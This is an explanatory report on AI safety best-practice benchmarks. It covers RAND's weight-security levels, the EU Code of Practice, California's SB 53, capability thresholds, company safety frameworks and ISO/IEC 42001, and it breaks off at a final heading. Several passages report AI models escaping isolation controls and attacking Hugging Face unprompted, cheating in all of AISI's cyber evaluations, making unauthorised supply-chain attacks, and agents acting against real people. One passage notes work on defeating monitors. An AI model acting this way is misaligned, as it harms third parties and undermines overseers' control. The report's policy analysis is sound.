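# Best-practice benchmarks for AI safety and how developers show they meet them

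## What is a benchmark of best practice for AI safety?

A benchmark of best practice for AI safety is a written description of good safety practice used to assess a developer's conduct. Laws, codes and company pledges increasingly call for developers of the most capable AI models to follow "best practice" or "the state of the art", but mostly leave other documents to define those terms. Someone then has to write down what good practice is, check whether developers follow it, and decide what happens when they don't.

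Older dangerous industries have had decades to settle on safety benchmarks. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, compares AI with nuclear facilities, which the Department of Energy sorts into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards. According to the proposal, AI has no comparable standard, so a handful of powerful developers write their own rules. That claim is too strong for Europe, which has had a fairly detailed code since 2025, but it fits the United States reasonably well.

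These companies are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Each law sets its own threshold, usually by the amount of computation used in training. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the evaluation group METR's guide for company staff, puts the threshold for California's SB 53 at 10^26 arithmetic operations, with stricter duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year. The threshold in the European Union's AI Act is 10^25.

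These rules concern severe risks: a model that helps someone build a biological or chemical weapon, a model that enables large-scale cyberattacks, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The European rules add large-scale manipulation. Some of this has already happened on a small scale. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, which nobody had instructed them to target.

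### Grading companies and testing models

In machine learning, a "benchmark" is normally a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score a model. A benchmark of practice is used to assess companies rather than models. For example, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grade AI companies in six domains, including governance and risk assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies 65 weighted criteria to the published policies of twelve companies. The criteria are adapted from risk management in AI and in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

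The two kinds of benchmark overlap because running good tests is part of good practice. If a developer reports that its model did badly on a test of bioweapons knowledge, an outsider can learn little from the score if the developer made only a half-hearted attempt to draw that knowledge out. The EU Code of Practice, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, therefore includes rules for testing. Evaluators must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to bring out what the model can do, and 20 business days is considered enough time for most evaluations.

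### Four levels of demand

How much a rule demands depends heavily on which word it uses. Protecting a model's weights from theft is a good running example. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they encode nearly everything it can do. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), explains why thieves would want them. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but someone who already had a model's weights could run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), with no restrictions or monitoring.

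RAND defined five security levels by what a system at each level can probably stop: amateurs at SL1, most opportunistic professionals at SL2, criminal syndicates and insiders at SL3, most standard operations by leading state hackers at SL4, and the top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. RAND called its list of measures for each level a benchmark.

The legal minimum is what a developer must do to avoid a penalty, and it can require little protection for model weights. California requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to follow what they publish, but the statute does not say how strong the protection must be. An Illinois law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 directly requires safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access, according to Nee in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI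 model weights*.

Common practice is what most developers actually do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies and lists weight security among their shared components, but the quality of that security is harder to see from outside. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that both companies were at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), which relays the same story, puts both firmly below it. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Faisal notes that Anthropic conceded in its own August risk report that its security was not good enough for its more capable models, and added that no frontier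 developer's was. A fair guess is that common practice among the leaders is around SL3, perhaps a little under, and smaller developers could be well below that.

Best practice is a higher bar than common practice, though people often treat the two as the same. The EU Code defines it as the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as best for assessing and reducing severe risks at a given time. Providers have to accept a method as the best one, but they don't have to use it. If two companies in ten run a costly safeguard and the other eight agree that it works best, it is arguably best practice already. The weakness of this definition is that it relies on the developers' own opinion, so the benchmark will have any blind spot they all share.

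RAND associated "industry best practices" with SL2, a lower level than the leading companies now seem to have reached. It meant good corporate IT security in general, such as keeping weights on servers and off laptops, holding encryption keys in a managed system, and bringing in outsiders to review defences. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND counted among the biggest risks at that level. For AI developers, the security measures listed in the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* are probably a better guide. They include decrypting weights only in temporary memory, rechecking at least every six months who and what has access, limiting how fast an interface can send out data, and running background checks on staff who could access unreleased weights.

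The Code defines state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from March 2026, is the fullest public outline of that forefront for securing model weights. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people who spend years on one operation with up to $1 billion. It proposes keeping the weights in sealed enclaves inside a network with no outside connection. A physical limit on the enclaves' outgoing bandwidth would keep the weights from leaving even if every other defence failed.

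Parts of SL5 do not exist yet, though Thiergart and colleagues aim to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Current commercial AI chips lack some of the hardware protection the group specifies, and reliably detecting hidden attacks in training data is still an open research problem. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private firms cannot reach SL5 on their own, because each added layer costs much more than the last while most of the benefit goes to society at large. If that is right, a company would need government help to comply with a law requiring SL5.

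All of these levels except the legal minimum can change without a formal amendment. A safeguard that only researchers discuss this year can become accepted best practice next year, so a developer that doesn't update its safeguards may no longer meet the benchmark.

### Laws, codes, standards and commitments

A law binds everyone within its scope and carries penalties, while a code of practice explains in practical detail how to behave well, often as a way of complying with a law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the EU Code as a voluntary tool for meeting the AI Act's rules. But the code is a reference point even for companies that refuse to sign it, as Meta did. These companies must show the European Commission some other adequate means of compliance. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines that suggest comparing the company's measures with the code's, and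 warn that such companies may receive more requests for information.

Other codes are not backed by such a law. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary guidance. The government wanted to turn it into a global standard through ETSI, a European standards body.

A technical standard is a set of requirements, usually from a recognised standards organisation, that others can apply and often check. Some standards have indirect legal force. Under the AI Act, a developer that follows a harmonised European standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means it is treated as meeting the law unless someone shows otherwise. A document does not gain any status just from being called a standard. The SL5 draft, for example, has "standard" in its title, but a non-profit task force wrote it.

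A voluntary commitment is a promise, like the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made around the Seoul summit in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts these among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compares. A law can later make a promise enforceable, as SB 53 does for a company's published safety policy.

These documents draw on one another, as the weights example shows. The AI Act requires cybersecurity in broad terms. The Code turns that requirement into a list of measures and asks each signatory to report how far its security aligns with international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's report. RAND had said that its levels were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", but about a year later they had a place in European regulation.

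### Steps, results and a company's own policy

Rules also differ in what they require. Some require a specific step, such as encrypting stored model weights with at least 256-bit security. Others require a result, such as preventing unauthorised access to weights in storage and in transit. Others require a company to write its own policy and follow it.

A benchmark that lists steps is easy to check, but the list can become outdated. A developer can complete every step and still have its model weights stolen by a route that the list's writers never considered. A benchmark that specifies results avoids this problem but is difficult to verify, because a year without a known theft may only mean that no capable attacker tried, or that one succeeded undetected. For security, the EU Code combines the two by listing steps and giving an objective for each. A developer can use a different measure if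 it can justify in writing that the measure achieves the same objective.

Rules that hold a company to its own safety policy suit a field where regulators know less than the companies do. Under SB 53, Kodama and Chen note, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. But the company also chooses how much to promise, and a vague promise is nearly impossible to break, so the rule can reward vagueness. Similarly, RAND noted that when security frameworks let each organisation define its own requirements, organisations can end up with "wildly different conceptions" of what good security takes. That may be tolerable when a company risks only its own money, but much less so when a theft would endanger everyone else. To limit the problem, the EU Code requires each signatory's policy to be state-of-the-art and specifies much of its content.

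### From benchmark to shortfall

Suppose a developer decides that its next model needs protection against state hackers. It would put that goal in its safety framework, a published document that sets out which severe risks the company tracks, what safeguards it applies and who makes the decisions. It would write a model report with the model's risk assessment, test results, safeguards and reasons for release. It might also make a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

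All of that comes from the developer. In an audit, an independent party uses non-public information to assess a developer against a stated standard or claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) examines how to do this rigorously at the leading companies. If RAND's assessments of Anthropic relied only on outside information, they were not audits in this sense, however accurate they were.

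Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's defences would stop criminals but not a state. The gap is the difference between what the benchmark requires and what the developer does. A remediation plan sets out how and by when the developer will close the gap, who is responsible, and what limits apply until then, such as keeping the model off the market.

### Timeline

- July 2023: White House voluntary commitments
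- October 2023: US Executive Order 14110
- November 2023: Bletchley Declaration
- May 2024: Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments; RAND's security levels
- June 2024: EU AI Act
- September 2024: veto of California's SB 1047
- January 2025: UK cyber security code for AI
- July 2025: EU Code of Practice
- September 2025: California's SB 53
- December 2025: New York's RAISE Act
- March 2026: draft SL5 standard
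- June 2026: US executive order on voluntary pre-release access
- July 2026: Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act
- August 2026: start of EU enforcement
- December 2026: *Financial Times* report on weight security

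## Who writes best practice for frontier AI?

AI companies have written most of the best practice for frontier AI, with help from non-profits and, more recently, government institutes. Lawmakers came last. They mostly took practices that several companies already had and turned parts of them into legal duties, so the companies have had a large say in the benchmark that regulators now apply to them. How much this matters depends on how practices change when they become law. Capability thresholds are one practice that has made it into law.

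### How capability thresholds reached the law

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must have stronger safeguards. Nobody knows years ahead how dangerous a model will be, so the company commits in advance to the safeguards it will apply if a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI's policy, which METR excerpts alongside those of eleven other companies, has two such levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" when it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards ready before release. It reaches "Critical" when, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Safeguards must then apply during development too, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model.

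METR, rather than a company, introduced the threshold idea in 2023. Anthropic adopted the first policy of this kind that September and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. On 27 October, just before hosting the first AI Safety Summit, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which lists nine processes that a good company policy might contain. One of them, "responsible capability scaling", was the threshold idea. Six others were things that leading companies had already promised that July, such as testing models and securing their weights. The government added the other two, on monitoring misuse and controlling training data.

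The British version was quite demanding. The UK government suggested that developers tie each threshold to specific, testable observations, so that people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed it. Developers could set lower "buffer" thresholds to trigger action early and reduce the risk of overshooting the dangerous ones. They would reassess the remaining risk after adding safeguards and prepare to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. They would also tell the authorities when a model met a threshold, and again before releasing it. The government admitted that the science of testing was too young to provide a complete set of observations.

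The practices on the list were voluntary. The government called them a "potential menu" and wrote that companies were "best placed to determine their applicability". The list included things companies already did as well as ideas that academics and campaigners were still only discussing.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks that state the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not published one.

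METR first compared these policies in August 2024, when every policy it studied used capability thresholds. In the December 2025 version, nine of twelve did. More policies used thresholds than before, but a smaller share of the total did. Because the idea was METR's own, its count is evidence that thresholds are popular but not independent evidence that they work.

By then the practice had entered two sets of rules. Under the EU Code of Practice, from July 2025, signatories must define "appropriate" tiers for each severe risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. California's SB 53, from September 2025, requires large developers to cover thresholds in their published frameworks. The practice went from proposal to law in about two years, which is fast for a safety rule.

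The structure became law, but neither California's provision nor the European Code's sets how much help with a bioweapon is too much. California's refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so the developer picks them. The Code is stricter because it requires companies to have further thresholds as their models improve, but companies still choose the levels. Britain hoped that independent observers would agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold. The Code reflects that hope by requiring thresholds to be "measurable", and California's provision on thresholds has no similar requirement.

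### What twelve company policies have in common

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve policies. Most are present in most of them, but the absences form a pattern.

| Element | Policies with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | none |
| Accountability | 12 | none |
| Updating the policy | 12 | none |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
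| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Drawing out full capabilities in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Six companies include all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere includes four. Apart from deployment safeguards, the elements that every company includes are easy to promise, such as updating the policy from time to time. Promises that could stop a project or produce an unwelcome test result are less common.

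The last row probably matters most for thresholds, because a company that tests half-heartedly can stay below its own threshold for a long time. Five of the twelve policies contain no commitment to avoid half-hearted testing.

A count like this is also generous, because METR recorded only whether an element was present. For accountability, it accepted an intention to set up some form of oversight. xAI's policy describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", which is hardly a commitment.

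Even the companies that have thresholds measure different things. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help with what a novice could get from the tools of 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. These baselines are nearly the same. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On that wording, a model might fall below the threshold because a rival's model already gives the same help. If every company reasoned that way, each new model would add only a little to the help already available, and that help could increase greatly over time without any model crossing a threshold.

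The companies also define their thresholds around people with different levels of expertise. Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons of mass destruction concerns someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, while G42's concerns someone with only introductory biology experience. Microsoft rates capabilities in words, from low to critical, because it wants flexibility in a young field. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical test scores. Outsiders can check these scores more easily, but a new generation of models can make them meaningless.

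The policies largely agree on which dangers to track. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research are the most common. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Cohere is the exception, listing malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code.

The EU Code bases best practice on what the leading providers accept, so having capability thresholds very likely counts as best practice. But the companies haven't agreed on where to set those thresholds, so no particular level counts.

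### Government institutes and the industry's forum

For a few years, governments mainly collected information about what companies were doing. On 12 October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave its own view of which technical practices and controls developers most urgently need. Its paper, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), followed the Prime Minister's commitment in September to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems.

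The institute says that AI capabilities have outpaced several of the practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a company is still developing a model. Older company policies tie many of their safeguards to release, so those safeguards would start too late if a model did damage inside the company's own systems during training or testing.

In other work from July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities, and published early lessons from trying to defeat the monitors that AI companies run internally. In September it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than the company's earlier models. The institute needs the practices it proposes as much as the companies do, because it has had a failure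 of its own. During a routine cyber test, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. On 1 October the institute described how it had tightened the security of its tests and what it still had to do.

The AI Security Institute says it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to contribute to an industry-wide effort, drawing on three years of testing and research, and hopes the resulting best practice can later inform formal technical standards. Unlike with thresholds, a public body would suggest a practice before most companies have adopted it, and the companies would then help develop it.

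The institute may only be able to persuade companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but point out that it cannot legally compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill. It therefore has a reason to avoid recommending anything those companies would strongly oppose. Its published findings about named companies' models suggest that it hasn't become lenient, though an outsider couldn't easily tell what it had decided not to ask for.

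In July 2026 ten members of an international network, including the UK, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, completed their first best-practice guidance, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members concentrate on the narrower job of working out how to test models, not on how companies should run themselves. The network's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes this work better than its old one, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. When the members met in Seoul that month with companies and civil society groups, they were still discussing open questions about testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

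The membership of such a group affects how far its guidance can reach. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that government institutes are well placed to help write standards because they have technical staff, an international mandate and the standing to bring people together. It considers three possible groupings: the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration, those countries plus China, and a globally inclusive group. The actual network is closest to the first and has no member from China, where DeepSeek is based. The AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro model was about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

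The companies have their own body for writing best practice, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It has begun a series of technical reports on implementing safety frameworks, based on the experience of the companies that adopted them first. This is useful because a published framework can contain little detail on how to carry it out. The Forum also treats the twelve published frameworks as a sign of "growing industry consensus", which seems a little optimistic given METR's comparison.

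The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* acknowledges that AI safety measurement is immature and that researchers have little scientific consensus to draw on. "Best" here means the best that practitioners have come up with so far. Engineers who follow best practice for bridges rely on a long record of bridges that stood up, but frontier AI has no comparable record.

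### The proposal for an industry standards body

Some company leaders want something with more authority than a forum. In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. By mid-September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites CNN's report that the essay prompted these talks and that they began before September's burst of public alarm about AI.

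The comparison with FINRA is attractive because FINRA's staff know the industry and it can change its rules faster than Congress can change a law. But FINRA also has legal backing. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, a government agency approves FINRA's rules, and a broker it expels generally can't stay in the business. If AI companies could leave their own body whenever it asked for something expensive, that body would lack the legal backing that makes FINRA's self-regulation work.

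Rubio-Licht makes much the same point about leverage, arguing that the tests are only a gesture of good faith unless something forces a company that fails them to fix the model or hold it back.

RAND has sketched a wider set of options for enforcing AI security. In one, an industry consortium certifies the firms that comply. In others, the government enforces standards for high-risk developers, or approves developers before federal agencies can use their models. The loosest is self-regulation, with the government supplying intelligence and technical help. Hassabis's proposal could end up close to the consortium or to government enforcement, depending on what powers, if any, Congress gave the new body.

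### Principles that nobody can test

Companies also support documents that are too general to serve as a benchmark. The newest is the set of ten Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, published on 4 December 2026. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles held with AI leaders in Scotland in September and confidential discussions afterwards. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the organisations whose people took part. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, citing the BBC, calls several of these firms signatories but adds that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

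One principle is that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design". Another, as The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) paraphrases it, is that prudence at the frontier is common sense. A company would be unlikely to admit to breaking either. One developer could release a model after a week of testing, while another with an equally capable model waited three months. Both could call themselves prudent, and the text would give an auditor no basis for disputing either claim.

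A capability threshold lets an auditor check whether the company wrote it down before running the tests, whether the model crossed it, and whether the promised safeguards were working on the day of release. Voluntary documents can be this specific too. For instance, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) calls on developers to verify containment after an incident before they let AI agents resume work, and the White House's September commitment now has dated deadlines.

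The Ditchley Foundation says the principles are meant to frame values and limits for judging choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system, and Hassabis praised the initiative because it looks beyond regulation. The principles were not intended as a benchmark. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said that engineers now have to put them into practice by settling who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring systems as they change, and being equipped to intervene. Until somebody does that, nobody can use the principles to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

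### Should companies write the rules for themselves?

The usual objection is that the companies are writing the rules that others will use to judge them. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says that any federal law must, at a minimum, not leave safety standards to developers alone.

This can be a problem even if everyone acts in good faith. If lawmakers base rules on common practice, a safeguard that companies find too costly never becomes common, so no outside body lists it and the law never requires it. Something like this seems to have happened to parts of the British list of 2023. The nine elements that METR found across company policies do not include telling the government when a model meets a threshold, though doing so would cost almost nothing compared with securing model weights against a foreign state.

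The companies' defenders reply that the companies have the technical knowledge. They see a model months before anyone else, and they know which tests a model can fool and which safeguards fail under load. Other sources of best practice are not obviously better. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) describes risk standards from fields like aviation and medical devices as tried and tested, but finds that AI standards predate general-purpose models and change too slowly for frontier models. Outsiders who wrote rules without the companies' help would probably get many of them wrong.

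This is a strong argument for consulting the companies but a weaker one for letting them decide. ARI itself grants that the labs have deep expertise. The remedy depends on why outsiders know less. If the main reason is that they can't get access to the models, a law requiring access could fix much of the problem, and the UK institute's record suggests that a public body with access learns quickly. If the reason is know-how that comes only from building the systems, governments will also have to hire people who have it. Both are probably true to some extent, but lack of access is easier to fix.

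The safeguards that company leaders propose mostly concern who does the checking. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants outside teams with "employee-like access" to verify that companies follow their safety practices, and that OpenAI supports a House bill requiring embedded evaluators. Elon Musk has called for rival companies, including Chinese ones, to test one another's models before release. These would be real improvements, but if a safety threshold is vague, an embedded evaluator will mostly confirm that the company met it without making it any clearer.

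Critics want to change who sets the standards. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that a regulator write them, using industry practice, the government's own technical analysis and independent research. The regulator could never lower a standard below a level already set, so the legal standard would hold even if common practice fell because all the leading companies weakened a safeguard together. This rule could preserve a safeguard that turns out to be useless, so the regulator would need to be able to replace it with something at least as protective. ARI would also have the scheme expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

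In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion in November. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop. The list begins with the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks, a step that was omitted when thresholds became law.

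Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change how companies behave without other measures, such as measurement standards and a duty to fix whatever the testers find. The two sets of proposals are more compatible than the argument between their supporters suggests. Evaluators working inside the companies would learn much about what models can do and which safeguards work, and a regulator would need that information to set a threshold based on evidence.

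## What do formal standards require, and what does a certificate prove?

Most formal AI standards require a company to run an orderly process for managing risk, and a certificate proves that an outside auditor examined that process and found it working. None of the main international, European or American standards sets a limit on how dangerous a model can be before its developer must hold it back, and companies still mostly decide that for themselves.

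Standards bodies have procedures that make it hard for a few companies to decide a standard's text on their own. That gives standards bodies one advantage over the companies and forums that wrote most of today's best practice, but it also makes the process slow.

### How committees write a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies. A member body proposes a topic, and if enough others want to take part, a committee of experts starts drafting. The committee circulates drafts and works through the comments until it reaches consensus, which ISO defines as general agreement with no sustained opposition on important points. The national bodies then vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. ISO estimates that the whole process usually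 takes about three years.

CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies writing standards for the AI Act, work in a similar way. They send a draft to their national members for an "enquiry", a round of comments and voting, and normally hold a formal vote on the revised text. In October 2025 they announced a faster route (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A draft that does well in the enquiry can now skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with any comments in the next version. CEN and CENELEC call this exceptional and temporary. It saves time, but a mistake that an expert spots during the enquiry may still appear in the published standard.

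EN 18286, the first standard for the AI Act, was hurried but still took almost a year to go from enquiry to legal effect. The enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, according to a catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. A later entry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, lists 11 June 2026 as the close of a formal vote, so the standard apparently didn't take the short cut of skipping that vote. It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. In the four months between the vote and that date, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and then its successor, according to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

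EN 18286 covers quality management, which is easy to standardize because ISO has had a general standard for it since 1987. A committee writing a standard for drawing out a model's hidden capabilities would have nothing comparable to copy. If it started now and took three years, the standard would come out in late 2029 and describe methods that were already a year or two old.

Formal AI standards are mostly about management, probably in part because technical tests can become outdated quickly. A list of good tests for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) may be out of date within a year, while a requirement to reassess risks at planned intervals will still make sense in ten years.

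### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI work. The standard is structured as a plan-do-check-act cycle.

A developer might worry that its model could help someone make a pathogen. It first decides which parts of the business its management system covers, makes someone responsible, assesses the risk and chooses how to reduce it. Then it carries out this plan, for example by running tests and installing filters. It checks the results with monitoring, internal audits and reviews by senior management. Finally, it acts on what it found, under a clause on corrective action, and starts the cycle again.

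According to Nexurion's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, an annex to the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives. 365agents' *ISO/IEC 42001*, from a company that is itself certified, says they cover areas including data, the life cycle of AI systems, their impacts, and relations with suppliers and customers. The controls are quite general, and Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* says that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". For example, one control has the company define and document how it will verify and validate an AI system, with criteria for using those measures. The company picks both the measures and the criteria, so a short multiple-choice quiz on virology could satisfy this control if the company documented it properly and could defend the choice.

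The company also chooses which controls apply to it and records the choice in a Statement of Applicability, with a reason for leaving out any control. An auditor can challenge a weak reason, but the choice rests on the company's own risk assessment. In this respect ISO/IEC 42001 resembles laws that require a developer to follow its own safety policy, though the standard gives much more detail on how to run such a policy.

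Private certification bodies, rather than ISO itself, audit companies in two stages. In Stage 1, the auditor reads the documents and judges whether the company is ready. In Stage 2, the auditor samples evidence that people follow the system. For instance, they might pick several recent product launches, ask for the risk assessment behind each and interview whoever approved it. The company therefore has to run the system for some time before Stage 2 to produce enough evidence to sample. Explore Agentic, a reference site on AI agents, puts the full process at six to twelve months. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

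The company pays its auditor, so somebody has to check the auditor. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for certification bodies, and national accreditation services decide which bodies are competent. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, the British accreditation service approved the British Standards Institution as its first certification body for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2026.

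### Which developers hold certificates?

CEPA reported that by August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft, AWS and IBM all held ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Each certificate covers only a stated scope, which the company chooses. *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust*, by the audit firm BDO, describes companies that start with a core set of services and add others later. Companies tend to include what matters most to their stakeholders, and some add their internal use of AI if stakeholders require it.

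Google's certificate covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. Microsoft lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. OpenAI's scope is broader. Its *Security & privacy* describes a management system for its consumer and business AI products and models, with OpenAI as both producer and provider. Anthropic posts its certificate on its Trust Center, the part of its website for security documents.

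Limiting a certificate's scope to products is reasonable for procurement, since a customer buying Copilot mostly needs to know about Copilot. Google's and Microsoft's lists consist of products, so they're less useful for severe risks that arise during training or testing. OpenAI's wording includes models, although "consumer and business" suggests it means models that customers can use.

Within its scope, a certificate is stronger evidence than the stated intentions that METR counted as accountability in company policies. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would expect to see who is responsible and some evidence that they did the job. A company that keeps no records or never reviews its risks should fail the audit.

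The certificate doesn't show that any particular model is safe or that its weights are well protected. OpenAI and Anthropic both hold certificates despite the reported weaknesses in their security. A management system can still be working as intended when staff find a serious risk and report it to the right executive, who then decides to accept it. Anthropic's admission that its security fell short might even be a sign that its process works.

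CEPA calls ISO/IEC 42001 "AI's first global trust mark". That seems to describe the market accurately, but a certificate should give people confidence in the company's paperwork and habits, and only indirectly in its models.

### The NIST framework

The main American counterpart is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions. *Govern*, which applies across the other three, means setting policies, assigning responsibility and building a culture in which staff take risk seriously. *Map* means working out what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. *Measure* means testing for those harms and tracking them over time. *Manage* means ranking the risks and deciding what to do about each, which can include not deploying the system.

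The framework goes further than ISO/IEC 42001 by calling for development and deployment to stop safely when catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage them. But it explicitly leaves the organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate, so a developer that sees no catastrophic risk has no reason to stop.

Companies cannot get an official certificate for following the NIST framework. NIST wrote it as a voluntary guide to outcomes that organisations can select and adapt. It sets no minimum that everyone must achieve, so an auditor would have no agreed point at which to fail a company. A consultant can still compare a company's work with the framework and write a favourable report, but no accreditation scheme covers such reports. Many companies use the framework alongside ISO/IEC 42001, with the ISO standard for the overall management system and the NIST functions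 for assessing a particular use of AI.

Some state laws can nevertheless give companies that follow the NIST framework a legal defence. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, provides a defence for a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review. To qualify, the company must also substantially comply with NIST's profile for generative AI, a supplement to the framework, or with another recognised framework. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation while following the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent.

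Neither law was mainly about frontier models. Colorado's dealt with AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, and Texas's bans certain harmful uses, such as systems built to encourage self-harm. The defences also depend on following a general process, so a developer could qualify for one without showing that its safeguards against bioweapons work.

### American guidance on testing frontier models

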